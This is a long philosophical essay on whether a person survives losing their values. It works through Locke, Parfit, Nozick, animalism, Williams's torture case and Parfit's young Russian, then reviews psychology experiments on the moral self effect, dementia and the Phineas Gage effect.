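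The strong view does not follow, because an agent can need some commitments without needing the ones it has. The view is most plausible when a change is sudden and complete, so that nothing the agent cared about before gives it any reason for what it cares about afterwards. Even then, its defenders would have to explain why the agent could not survive such a change with its memories intact. Ruth, by contrast, changed over a whole winter, partly because of a scruple about honesty that she had learned from the nuns.

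## Whether a person survives the loss of their values

Ruth's change was slow, and it left her honesty and her love for her sister in place. A faster and more thorough change is a better test of the main theories of personal persistence. Suppose instead that Ruth went to bed one night in February as devout as ever and woke up without any of her central values. She no longer believes in God, sees nothing wrong with lying, and feels nothing for her sister, her nephew or her husband. She now wants money and admiration. Her body and memories are the same. She remembers making a sincere promise at the baptism to help bring up her nephew in the faith.

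The question is whether the woman who wakes up is numerically the same person as the one who went to bed.

### Locke and memory

*Personal Identity and Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains John Locke's view that a later person is the same as an earlier one if her consciousness "can be extended backwards" to the earlier one. Philosophers usually take this to mean that she remembers the earlier person's thoughts and experiences. Locke did not think she needed the same body. On his view, if his little finger were cut off and his consciousness went with it, the finger would be the same self that had cared about his whole body the day before.

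On Locke's view, the woman who wakes up is Ruth because she remembers going to bed, whatever her values are now. If she had kept all her values but lost all her memories, Locke would have to say that Ruth no longer existed.

Locke called "person" a forensic term because he wanted his account to determine who is responsible for which actions. He believed that on the Day of Judgment, people will answer for the actions their consciousness extends to. The woman who wakes up would therefore answer for every lie Ruth told and could take credit for Ruth's kindnesses, even though she now considers them a waste of time.

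Locke's critics showed that memory alone cannot make someone the same person over time. Parfit gives the example that he cannot remember putting on his shirt this morning, though he was the one who put it on. Thomas Reid imagined a boy who steals apples, becomes a brave officer, and later a general. The officer remembers stealing the apples at forty, but by eighty the general has forgotten the theft and still remembers his exploits as an officer. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is impossible if "is" means numerical identity. Joseph Butler objected that people can remember only their own experiences, so memory can reveal who someone is but cannot make her that person.

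Locke's successors answer Reid by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories. They answer Butler with "quasi-memory", an apparent memory caused in the right way by an experience, whoever had that experience. Values become relevant because of a separate worry, that a person seems able to survive complete amnesia. If she can, something besides memory must be able to make her the same person afterward.

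### Parfit's connections

In Parfit's account, psychological connectedness consists of direct connections between a person at one time and the same person at another. A memory connects her to an earlier experience, and an intention connects her to the later act that carries it out. A belief, a desire or any other psychological feature connects her to her earlier self if she still has it. There may be several thousand such connections from one day to the next, or only one.

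Parfit calls connectedness "strong" if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. He does not think anyone could define precisely how many connections are enough, but he thinks half is. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. On the psychological criterion, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no one else is also continuous with that past person.

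Parfit needs a chain of overlapping connections because, as Reid's example of the general shows, strong connectedness can run out over a long life. Parfit is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and was strongly connected yesterday to himself the day before, but he has few direct connections to himself twenty years ago. He is still continuous with that earlier self because the chain of day-to-day connections links them.

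We can apply this to Ruth with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 direct connections hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life, so 500 are enough. Forty of Ruth's 1,000 connections are central values, and the rest are memories, factual beliefs, skills, habits and small intentions. Overnight she loses the 40 values and keeps the other 960 connections. The table shows the result if each value counts as much as 1, 24 or 50 ordinary connections.

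| Weight of each value | Total on an ordinary day | What she keeps | Share kept | Strongly connected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 960 | 96% | Yes |
| 24 | 1,920 | 960 | 50% | Only just |
| 50 | 2,960 | 960 | 32% | No |

The same things happen to Ruth in each row. She easily survives the night if all connections count equally, but not if a value counts for more than 24 ordinary connections.

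Parfit's theory does not determine which row is right. He states his threshold as a number of connections. Some weighting seems reasonable, since it would be odd if Ruth's love for her sister counted no more than her memory of what she had for supper. But that leaves open whether her love should count ten times as much or a hundred. Surveys could show what weights most people use, but most people might be wrong.

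One of his distinctions would make values count for more. He notes that some connections, such as knowing how to speak or swim, are not distinctive because everyone has them. Suppose 400 of the 960 connections Ruth keeps are of this kind and we leave them out. She then keeps 560, and the weight at which she stops surviving falls from 24 to 14. We still cannot tell whether the true weight is above or below 14.

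The speed of the change also matters. Suppose that Ruth replaces her forty central values, one each week. Even if each value has a weight of 50, on the day of an exchange she keeps 2,910 out of 2,960, or about 98%. No weight would be high enough to break the chain, because each exchange replaces only 2.5% of her central values. After forty weeks she has none of her original values, just like the woman who woke up in February, but she is certainly Ruth.

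This is a problem for anyone who wants to base the strong constitutive view on psychological continuity. Even if values are weighted heavily, it follows at most that a person would not survive losing them all at once. People who lose their values usually do so gradually, as Ruth did. On a continuity view they survive, provided no single value has most of the weight and is lost suddenly.

The cause of the change may matter too. Parfit describes a narrow version of the criterion, on which continuity must have its normal cause. On this version, a person's character is continuous even through radical change if she brought the change about deliberately, or if it came from growing older or was a natural response to experience. Her character is not continuous if someone produced a radical and unwanted change by tampering with her brain. This fits the feeling that the pacifist who took the pill had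 lost something that the pacifist who read and argued had not. But Parfit prefers wider versions, which allow any reliable cause, or any cause at all.

He does think character matters a great deal. He says he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character. On Locke's view, he would survive the surgery but not the amnesia.

### Nozick's closest continuer

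Robert Nozick's theory, which Barrette (2008) explains in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, seems to supply the missing weights. A continuer of Ruth is someone who grows out of Ruth's properties, or whose existence those properties cause or explain. The continuer is Ruth if she is close enough to Ruth and nobody else is closer. Closeness has many dimensions, and the weight of each depends on what the person herself cares about.

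The difficulty is that Ruth's values set the weights, and this Ruth wakes up with different values. Before she went to bed, she might have given each of her values a weight of 50. By that standard, the woman who wakes up keeps only 32% of what matters and may not be close enough to be Ruth. But the woman who wakes up thinks those values were silly. If she gives each of them a weight of 1, she keeps 96% and has no doubt that she is Ruth.

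Nozick allows people to revise their own weights. On his account, a person makes herself a single self by grouping certain past and present things together as hers. She usually groups them much as she did before, but she can also group them in an entirely new way, which Barrette calls a "revolutionary self-synthesis". Barrette finds Nozick's position on such cases ambiguous, but thinks it implies that the person always survives. One reason is that we can care about something in a way that passes to whatever is closest to it. If Ruth cares about her own survival in this way, her concern will pass to the woman who wakes up, since there is no better candidate.

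Barrette thinks this is too generous. He accepts that Saul of Tarsus survived his conversion on the road to Damascus. Saul had persecuted Christians, and this gave his later preaching of their faith much of its meaning. But other radical changes take no meaning from what came before. Barrette separates the two cases using Nozick's view that value is a kind of unity among diverse things. He argues that a change preserves a person to the extent that it increases value in this sense, and that the person's identity becomes less determinate if the change decreases it.

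By this standard the real Ruth does fairly well, since her honesty helped lead her out of the Church, and the woman who swapped love for money overnight does badly. But the standard makes it hard to say that anyone has simply become worse. If a generous man turns cruel, his old friends think that *he* has become worse, and they would be puzzled to hear that his cruelty made it less clear whether he was the man they knew. People also disagree about which changes are improvements, so Ruth's priest and an atheist colleague could agree on everything that happened to her that winter and still disagree about how far she had survived it.

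### Animalism

Eric Olson's view, called animalism, is that each of us is a human organism and exists for as long as that organism does, so a person can survive the loss of their values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, each of us was once a fetus and then an infant, and any of us could end up in a permanent vegetative state. Humans in these conditions lack the psychology of a person, so being a person must be like being a teenager, which is something we become and may outlive.

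According to animalists, the woman who wakes up is Ruth because she is the same organism as the one who went to bed. Her values and memories are irrelevant, so she would still be Ruth if she had lost both.

The usual objection is based on an imagined transplant. Suppose surgeons move Ruth's cerebrum, the part of her brain that supports her memories and character, into another body, and keep the organism they took it from alive. Most people think Ruth would go with her cerebrum. An animalist has to say that Ruth stays behind, unconscious, and that the person who now has her cerebrum wrongly believes she is Ruth. The bioethicist David DeGrazia, who defends a view like Olson's, admits this conflict is a real difficulty but replies that it is much less of a problem in the world as we know it.

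The objection does not show that Ruth has ceased to exist, because nobody moves a brain in her case. It does suggest that people who ask whether someone has survived are often interested in her mind. An animalist can accept this, and can even allow that one agent ended that night, provided that being that agent was only a phase in the life of an animal that still exists.

### The young Russian

On most of these theories, people have no say in what counts as their own survival. One of Parfit's characters tries to claim one.

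A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only by him with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind and asks for it. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me." If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist, and to regard her husband as only "his corrupted later self". She promises. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

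The wife has some reason to refuse her husband. She loved and married the young man, and she may feel that giving in to the older one would betray him. Parfit compares her promise to one made to a man who has since died, to help his children. Nobody can release her from such a promise, because the only person who could have done so is gone.

He also argues that nothing simpler explains why she might feel bound. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore his later begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. But the middle-aged Russian is of sound mind, and people of sound mind can normally release others from any promise made to them. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order, and then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. So if the wife is right that her husband cannot release her, it must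 be because he is in some sense not the one she made the promise to.

By Parfit's own criterion, the husband is numerically the same person as the young man, because his ideals faded over many years and from ordinary causes. Talk of an "earlier self" and a "later self" marks weak connectedness within one life, and Parfit lets the speaker decide where to draw the line. He compares the wife to someone who divides Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. He also says that people can misuse this way of talking, since a man who robbed a bank this morning cannot escape responsibility by blaming his past self.

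Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the wife cannot consistently reason like this. If one self cannot release her from a promise made to another, then presumably one self cannot bind another either. But the young man signed away land that his later self would inherit. Parfit allows that people may be able to bind only their present selves. Beck's objection also depends partly on timing. If the young man had already owned the land and given it away at once, a later self would have had nothing to complain about.

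The wife has changed too, since Beck supposes that twenty years have passed, long enough on Parfit's account for anyone's psychological connections to weaken considerably. If the husband is a new self, she may be one too, and no longer bound by her younger self's promise. Beck adds that the usual marriage vow ends at death. If the young man's change of self amounts to his death, she is his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

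A simpler objection seems more important. When the husband lost his socialism, he did not lose all his memories, character traits and projects. As Beck says, the wife made her promise to the whole young man, "not only to the socialist aspect of him". Much of that young man remains in the husband who now asks to be let off. If her obligation survives because she keeps some of her connections to the past, some of his right to release her should survive for the same reason.

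The young man was also deciding for someone else, his older self, how much each trait matters. At twenty-five he thought that only his ideals were essential. At fifty he may think that his marriage and sense of humour were always the important part, and that his socialism was just something he had read. The older man knows things that the young man did not, but he has also forgotten how to care about things that once mattered to him. Nothing in the story makes either of them the better judge of which traits are essential.

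The wife might still be right to refuse. Her husband foresaw this conversation and asked her not to give in, and her promise to resist his change of mind would be pointless if he could cancel it by changing his mind. The peasants may also have been counting on the land. Neither reason requires her to believe that the young man has ceased to exist.

### Fear of tomorrow's pain

The Russian regards the loss of his ideals as the end of him. Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, gives a reason to doubt that anyone could maintain this view if he himself faced physical harm.

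He begins with a case that seems to favour psychological theories. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that swaps their memories and characters. Afterwards one of the two resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Suppose A, choosing selfishly, asks for the money to go to the person with B's body, and the experimenter does the opposite. The person with B's body will complain that this is not what he chose. So he seems to be A, now in B's body.

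Williams then describes a case that sounds quite different. A man who has you in his power says he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning and everything else you now remember. This does not reassure you, because you could wake up after an accident with no memory and in great pain. He says you will also have false memories that fit the life of another living person. You would surely still be frightened, and also horrified at the prospect of going mad.

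But this is one half of the exchange between A and B, told to A in advance. Williams sets out the steps between them:

1. A loses his memory.
2. His character changes too.
3. He acquires invented memories.
4. His new character and memories match those of B, a real person.
5. They match because the experimenter has copied them from B's brain.
6. B receives A's character and memories in return.

After each step, the experimenter tortures the person with A's body. A has good reason to be afraid at step 1, and none of the later steps seems to give him a reason to stop, including the last, which only adds something that happens to somebody else.

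The change of character is the step that matters most here, and Ruth's case is milder because she keeps her memories. Suppose that on the evening before her change, a doctor tells her that she will wake up without any of her values, and that at ten o'clock a dentist will drill into one of her teeth without an anaesthetic. She will dread the drilling. The loss of her values, including her love for her sister, would be a very strange reason to tell her not to worry.

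Williams chose pain because it depends so little on a person's beliefs or character. Other fears depend on these more. A man who is terrified of heights has less reason to fear finding himself on a mountain if someone will cure him of the terror first. Similarly, Ruth has no reason to expect that she will be miserable on her first Sunday without Mass. She may still be horrified at losing her values, as many people are at the prospect of becoming contented and mad, but she would dread this in addition to the drill.

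### What a psychological theorist can reply

One reply is that the captor assumes the answer by calling the person he will torture "you". Williams agrees that this wording is not neutral, but he sees no reason why it should be, since the listener seems able to follow the captor at every step. We are inclined to say that two people have exchanged bodies when we look at both from outside, but we expect to feel the torture ourselves when we imagine that the captor is speaking to us. Ninan (2021) notes in *Williams on the Self and the Future* that much of the later discussion has been about how to interpret this difference.

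A psychological theorist can also agree that Ruth should be afraid. On Locke's view she will still exist at ten o'clock, because the woman in the dentist's chair will remember going to bed. She will also still exist on Parfit's view, if all her connections count equally. Her fear is a problem only for a theory, such as the strong constitutive view, that gives values so much weight that losing them would end her. Williams's argument is therefore a stronger objection to that view than to psychological theories in general.

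Parfit has a more radical reply for someone who will lose both their memory and their character. He imagines a surgeon with a large number of switches, each of which removes a few of the patient's memories, adds a few of Napoleon's, and makes the patient's character slightly more like Napoleon's. The first two switches, for example, make the patient more bad-tempered and no longer upset by the sight of people being killed, changes he would clearly survive. It is hard to believe that any one further switch could decide whether he lives or dies, so it seems that he would survive them all.

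The same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. We know that some piles are borderline heaps, and that no missing fact would settle whether they are heaps. Parfit thinks the same is true of people. On his view, the patient survives the first few switches but not all of them, and in between, the question of whether he survives has no answer. Once he knows exactly which memories and traits will remain, there is nothing else to know. Parfit calls such a question "empty".

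Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, observed that we seem to believe any future person must be either us or someone else. Most people find this belief very hard to give up, and Williams explains why it is so hard when pain is involved. If the patient imagines how the torture will feel, he has assumed that he will be there. If he decides he cannot imagine feeling it, he has assumed that he will not. He cannot half expect the pain on the grounds that he will be half the person who feels it.

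Parfit answers that theories based on the body face the same problem. Suppose scientists replace some of a man's cells with exact duplicates. He would survive the replacement of 1%, but if a complete replacement would kill him, there must be some percentage at which he dies. No experiment could find it, because whoever woke up would think he was the original. In a further series, the scientists change both the man's body and his mind, a little more in each case. In the last case, they destroy him and build a replica of Greta Garbo at thirty, which he certainly does not survive. So either there is a sharp line that nobody could ever discover, or some questions about survival are empty.

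This is a good argument that there are empty questions about survival. But a frightened man in the middle of the series still would not know what to feel, so Williams's puzzle remains. Williams himself thought that A, if choosing selfishly, should probably act as if he would stay in his own body, but that this would be risky.

Williams also anticipated a problem for Nozick's closest continuer theory, which was published eleven years later. On that theory, A might be the person with A's body after step 5 but not after step 6, because B's body then holds a better candidate, even though the person with A's body is exactly alike in both cases. Williams thought that lawyers could reasonably settle who owns property by looking for the best claimant, but that nobody could direct their fears this way.

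### If identity is not what matters

Parfit concludes that people care about the wrong thing when they ask whether they will survive. He imagines people who reproduce by dividing, like amoebae. The first of them, Eve, divides into Secunda and Tertia, who both begin with all her memories, intentions and traits. They are two people, so they cannot both be Eve, and it would be arbitrary to pick one. But Eve's relation to each of them lacks nothing that her relation to her own future self would have had if she had never divided. Parfit thinks dividing is about as good for her as ordinary survival. If so, what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, and identity matters only because it usually comes with them.

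Parfit imagines people whose bodies last forever, but whose memories and characters change gradually until, after five hundred years, no distinctive psychological connections are left. Their psychological continuity never breaks, so they are immortal in a sense. But one of them who says "I once explored the Himalayas" may remember nothing about the trip and have nothing in common with the explorer.

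For this reason, Parfit rejects the idea that only continuity matters. He could stop loving everyone he now loves without any break in continuity, and he would greatly regret it. He also wants his life to have some unity, and does not want to keep changing what he cares about. Ruth would have lost this unity in the forty-week exchange, even though each day would have been continuous with the next.

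But less connectedness is not always worse. Suppose a hypnotist removes a woman's laziness, untidiness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, along with all her memories of a wretched life. She would be much less connected to her earlier self, and she might be delighted. Parfit says that the value of a person's relation to someone in the future depends both on how connected they are and on whether the person thinks well of what that future someone will be like. Suppose instead that only socialism and Wagner give a man's life meaning, and he is about to merge with a conservative who hates Wagner. The resulting person would have no ear for music and no settled politics, which for the man might be nearly as bad as death.

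Ruth probably faced something nearly as bad as death that night. The future she expected contained almost nothing she would have thought worth living for, since the woman in it would want none of the things that gave Ruth's life its point. In Williams's terms, she had lost all her ground projects. But she had not died, since a dead woman would not have felt the drill.

Some Kantian critics argue that even if Parfit is right about what people are, we have good practical reasons to set his theory aside when we deliberate. Korsgaard, for example, thinks that someone deciding what to do must see herself as one agent who will carry out the decision. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that these arguments fail. They do have some force for ordinary planning, since Ruth cannot book a holiday without assuming that she is the one who will go on it. It is less clear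 that they help her on the evening before her change, when she knows that nobody will want to carry out the plans she makes.

If Parfit is right, we should replace the question of whether Ruth survived with several others, most of which have answers that come in degrees. In his example about blame, a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve any punishment, because so little connects him to his twenty-year-old self. He also finds it plausible that a promise binds a person less when she is less connected to the self who made it.

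The idea that people owe less when they lose their values seems wrong about debts like the two thousand pounds Ruth owes her sister. If ceasing to care about honesty reduced what people owed, those who cared least about it would owe the least. Ruth's sister could ask for the money back and still grieve for Ruth.

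## How people judge identity when beliefs and values change

Parfit expects his readers to see why the young Russian's wife might refuse her husband, and Williams expects them to fear the torture. Such arguments depend on how people react to a case, and professional philosophers are an unusual group. Psychologists and some philosophers have therefore tested similar cases on hundreds of volunteers with no special training. These experiments can show which changes lead people to call someone a different person and what they mean by it, though they cannot settle whether anyone survives the loss of her values. The findings bear on the strong constitutive view because it is appealing partly because it seems natural to call someone like Ruth a different person.

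### The moral self effect

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) gave 148 Americans a story set in 2049 about Jim, who injures his head in a car accident and has the damaged parts of his brain replaced. Each participant read one of five endings. After the surgery, Jim either thinks and acts as he did before, can no longer recognise objects, remembers nothing from before the accident, no longer wants anything, or has lost his moral conscience, so that he cannot tell right from wrong and is unmoved by other people's suffering. Participants then rated their agreement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

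The average rating was 2.3 when nothing had changed and 2.7 when Jim could not recognise objects. It was 3.7 when he had lost his memories, and also when he had lost his desires. The average passed the neutral point of 4 only when he had lost his conscience, reaching 4.8. Psychologists call this the moral self effect. Some participants thought that memory mattered only indirectly. One reasoned that without anything he had learned growing up, Jim would have a different character and therefore be a different person.

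In a second experiment, 209 Americans rated how much a person would change after taking each of 62 imaginary pills, from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different). Each pill would permanently remove one trait and leave everything else unchanged. Moral traits averaged 61% and personality traits such as shyness 52%, while memories, desires and perception each averaged about 40%. Ratings for individual traits varied much more than these category averages.

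| What the pill removes | Average change |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 74% |
| The ability to recognise loved ones | 69% |
| Traumatic memories | 66% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64% |
| Shyness | 57% |
| Religious piety | 52% |
| Nearsightedness | 32% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | 20% |
| The ability to recognise celebrities | 19% |

No longer recognising a wife seemed far worse than no longer recognising a film star, though the two presumably take much the same ability. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that people care about a memory or a skill largely because of its connection to relationships.

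Religious piety had the lowest score of the twelve moral traits. On these averages, a pill that removed only Ruth's piety would change her slightly less than one that removed her shyness. But Ruth also lost her prayers, her Sunday routine and her view of her marriage, which the imaginary pills would leave in place.

The same pattern appeared in less medical settings. When 118 people had to choose which of two traits would survive reincarnation, they chose honesty in 89% of its pairings and messiness in 6%, and they chose every moral trait more often than intelligence or creativity. People who did not believe in reincarnation made similar choices. Another 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years earlier, when he was 25. They thought moral changes, such as becoming cruel or generous, altered his "true self" by 62% on average, compared with 45% for changes in personality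 and 36% for changes in memory. They also rated how common each change was and tended to think rarer changes mattered less, so moral changes did not score highly just because they are unusual.

These results bear less directly on changes in commitments than they appear to. Jim loses the capacity to make moral judgements at all, whereas Ruth and the pacifist keep that capacity and use it to reach new conclusions. Someone can also say that a change altered an old friend's true self by 62% without meaning that the friend no longer exists.

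### Relatives of people with dementia

*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) surveyed 248 people from online support groups about someone they knew with one of three diseases. About three quarters described a spouse or partner. Frontotemporal dementia (76 patients) often makes people dishonest, tactless and cold. Alzheimer's disease (114) is better known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS (58), served as a comparison because it mainly takes away control of the muscles.

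| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = not at all, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How much has the illness impaired daily life? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so severity does not explain why patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed most changed.

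To find out which symptoms were responsible, Strohminger and Nichols had the relatives rate how far each patient had changed in 15 moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and 15 others, such as humour and curiosity. The relatives also reported memory loss, depression, and problems with language and movement. A statistical model estimated how well each kind of change predicted the sense that the patient had become someone else, holding the other kinds constant. If two patients differed by one standard deviation in moral change, the model predicted a difference of 0.73 standard deviations in that sense. For language problems, the predicted difference was 0.15 standard deviations. Memory loss, depression and changes in the non-moral traits made no measurable difference.

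The finding about memory is less certain for Alzheimer's disease. Among those patients, moral change was again the only significant predictor (its coefficient is reported as 0.56 in one place and 0.52 in another). But memory loss had a coefficient of 0.28, and 114 patients are too few to reliably distinguish an effect of that size from none. Each patient's ratings also all came from the same relative. A woman who already feels that her husband is no longer the same person may be more likely to call him disloyal, which would strengthen the link between moral change and lost identity without showing which came first.

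The relatives also probably did not think a patient had literally been replaced. Asking whether he is the same person *underneath* already assumes that he is there. In earlier research quoted in the paper, one patient's wife said it was "as if a different person has crawled into" his skin, and she probably meant this as a comparison.

### Shared and contested moral beliefs

The pacifist changes one moral belief but keeps his conscience. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) studied changes of this kind in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*. They asked 103 Americans to imagine a pill that changed one thing about them, or about a stranger called Chris, and to rate the effect from 0% to 100%. The moral beliefs included some that nearly everybody shares, such as that murder is wrong, and some that are controversial, such as beliefs about abortion.

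| What the pill changes | Change to oneself | Change to Chris |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared moral beliefs | 41% | 43% |
| Memories | 36% | 36% |
| Controversial moral beliefs | 35% | 36% |
| Preferences | 28% | 27% |

The difference between shared moral beliefs and memories was not statistically reliable in this experiment, but it was in a second one with 266 people, where the averages were 49% and 40%. The comparison is slightly biased against memory because the pill only made someone remember an event differently, which is a much milder change than amnesia.

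Even a new opinion about murder left people, by their own estimate, less than halfway to being completely different. The ranking is also awkward for the constitutive view because people gave the most weight to beliefs that, like Wittgenstein's hinges, nearly everyone shares. Pacifism is controversial, so it belongs with the beliefs that scored lower, although it distinguishes a pacifist from his neighbours far more than his belief that murder is wrong does.

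In the second experiment, some participants read that the pill changed things Chris cared about very deeply, and others that it changed things Chris did not care much about. The average change was 50% for the first group and 40% for the second. This suggests people give some weight to what the person herself endorses, as Frankfurt would want.

To find out why shared beliefs count for more than controversial ones, Heiphetz and her colleagues asked another 115 people how important each belief was to them and how much changing it would affect their relationships with others in their community. In their statistical model, shared beliefs scored 17 points higher than controversial ones. When they accounted for the effect on relationships, the difference fell to about 8 points and was no longer statistically reliable. The personal importance of the beliefs did not explain the difference nearly as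 well. For example, someone who stops thinking that stealing is wrong would probably lose most of her friends, whereas people on either side of the abortion debate can usually find others who agree with them.

If this explanation is right, where a person lives affects how much she seems to change. Suppose two women lose the same faith for the same reasons, one in a village where everybody goes to Mass and the other in a city where hardly anyone does. The villager's relationships will suffer more, so her neighbours should find her more changed. But both women have lost the same commitments, so on the constitutive view both or neither should count as new agents.

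### Becoming kinder and becoming crueller

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railroad worker. He survived, but was reportedly so much ruder and more impulsive afterwards that friends said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have cited him as evidence that a large enough change of character seems to make someone a different person. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, noticed that Gage had also changed for the worse, and tested whether the size of the change or its direction leads people to judge that he was no longer the same person.

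Half of his 140 participants read about an extremely kind Phineas who becomes extremely cruel after the accident, and the other half read about a cruel Phineas who becomes kind. They then read that a character called Art thinks one person has changed, while another called Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and the man after the accident is someone else. Participants rated whom they agreed with, from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart). The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

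Tobia found a similar difference, 3.63 against 2.85, with another 140 people and two versions of Parfit's young Russian. In the original version he is a socialist who loses his ideals, and in the other he is at first determined to keep the land from the peasants but later wants to give it to them. This experiment is harder to interpret because Art and Bart also argued about whether the husband could release his wife from her promise, so a participant who wanted the peasants to have the land had a reason to side with Bart in the first story and Art in the second.

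So people react differently to changes of the same size in opposite directions. But all four averages are below 4, which means even when Phineas became cruel, participants on average sided with Art, who thought Phineas was the same person.

### One person or two

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that psychologists had misread answers like these. They think that when people deny someone is the same person, they usually mean he is no longer similar to how he was, which is a claim about qualitative rather than numerical identity. Tobia had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by having Bart say that Phineas no longer exists, but people also say such things about old friends who have changed.

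Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, devised a way to ask about numerical identity without using the words "same person". In ordinary speech, we keep calling someone "he" to show that we are still talking about one individual. Someone who says that Reid's general stole apples when *he* was a boy is committed to the boy and the general being one person, however much she thinks he has changed.

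They gave Tobia's story to 301 people, adding that Phineas grew up in Brooklyn, and asked three kinds of question. The first was Tobia's own question about Art and Bart. The second asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. The third asked whether participants agreed with statements about the man after the accident, such as that he was born in Brooklyn, or that he was originally kind and became cruel. Before the main analysis, they removed 33 participants who had counted three or more people in the story.

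| Question | Phineas becomes kind | Phineas becomes cruel |
|---|---|---|
| Art or Bart? (7 = strongly with Bart) | 2.65 | 3.32 |
| Share who counted one person | 93% | 92% |
| "He was born in Brooklyn" (1 = strongly agree) | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| "He was originally … and then …" (1 = strongly agree) | 1.58 | 1.64 |

Tobia's result replicated, with almost the same averages. But the direction of the change did not affect the other answers, and in both stories over nine in ten participants said there was only one person. Many of those who at least partly agreed with Bart must therefore have thought that only one person was involved. Schwenkler and his colleagues report that a second experiment, with 183 participants and a version of Jim's story, extended these findings.

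They also noticed that the wording of the original story about Jim implied an answer. Saying that the patient has "lost" his conscience, or can "no longer" tell right from wrong, implies that he had one before, and so that he existed before. They wrote instead that the patient has no conscience. The change is small, but it shows how hard it is to describe a loss of values without assuming that the same person survived it.

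A defender of the strong view could reply that participants were counting human beings. Someone asked how many people are in a room usually counts human bodies, and the strong view allows that one human body could belong to two agents in turn. This may partly explain the participants' answers, but it does not explain why they so readily said that the later man was originally kind, since on the strong view the kind agent is gone and the cruel one was never kind. The defender would have to say that "he" refers only to the human being even when the sentence is about his character.

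### Belief in a good true self

One explanation of what people mean when they are tempted to side with Bart, and why they are more tempted when Phineas becomes cruel, is that they believe everyone has a true self, deep down, and that it is good. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) found that people were more willing to think a change revealed someone's true self if it was a change for the better. If this explanation is right, people think Phineas's true self emerges when he goes from cruel to kind and is hidden when he goes from kind to cruel.

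Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on who is judging. Ruth's divorced friend may think the change revealed who Ruth really is, while her priest may think it concealed her true self, even though they agree on exactly what she now believes.

The belief does not seem to be limited to Americans. According to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, researchers have also found it among Russians, whom the article calls notoriously misanthropic, and among Tibetan Buddhists, whose doctrine denies that there is a self. A registered replication of the 2014 research, with about 800 participants, added a question about the "surface self". *Reply to decision letter #372* reports average surface-self ratings of 47.4 for good changes, 47.6 for bad changes and 54.3 for morally neutral ones. If people simply attributed good changes to the true self and bad ones to the surface self,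 bad changes should have scored higher than good ones, but the two averages were almost the same.

### Failing to be oneself

Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* has since developed this explanation by comparing Phineas with other cases in which something counts as a thing of a certain kind in one sense but not in another. Imagine a physics professor who runs experiments and publishes papers but does not care about the truth and clings to her theory whatever the evidence. People tend to agree that she is a scientist in one sense, but that ultimately she is not truly a scientist. They do not think it makes sense to say this kind of thing about a second cousin. Knobe and others call concepts like "scientist" dual character concepts because people apply them by two standards. For "scientist", one standard concerns fairly superficial features, such as having a laboratory,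 and the other concerns what Knobe calls characteristic values, or what being a scientist is really about.

He suggests that people think about individuals in the same way. By one standard, the man after the accident is obviously Phineas, and no bank would refuse him Phineas's money on the grounds that he was someone else. By the other standard, he fails to live up to what Phineas was all about. That is a criticism of him only because he is Phineas. Barack Obama also fails to live up to what Phineas was all about, but nobody would criticize him for it.

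Knobe asked 205 people how much they agreed with a sentence that combined both standards. According to the sentence, the man is obviously Phineas in one sense, but he is not truly Phineas once one considers what being Phineas really involves. Average agreement was 5.5 out of 7 when Phineas became cruel and 4.6 when he became kind. Knobe takes the 5.5 as evidence that this sentence captures people's opinion better than Bart's does. That seems right, although anyone may find a sentence easier to accept when it starts with such a large concession.

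When Phineas became kind, some people agreed with the sentence and others disagreed, with little visible pattern. Knobe expected this. In earlier research, people who read about a good man thought he was good deep down, but people who read about a bad man disagreed about what he was like deep down. Those who think the cruel Phineas was always good deep down should find him more himself after the accident than before.

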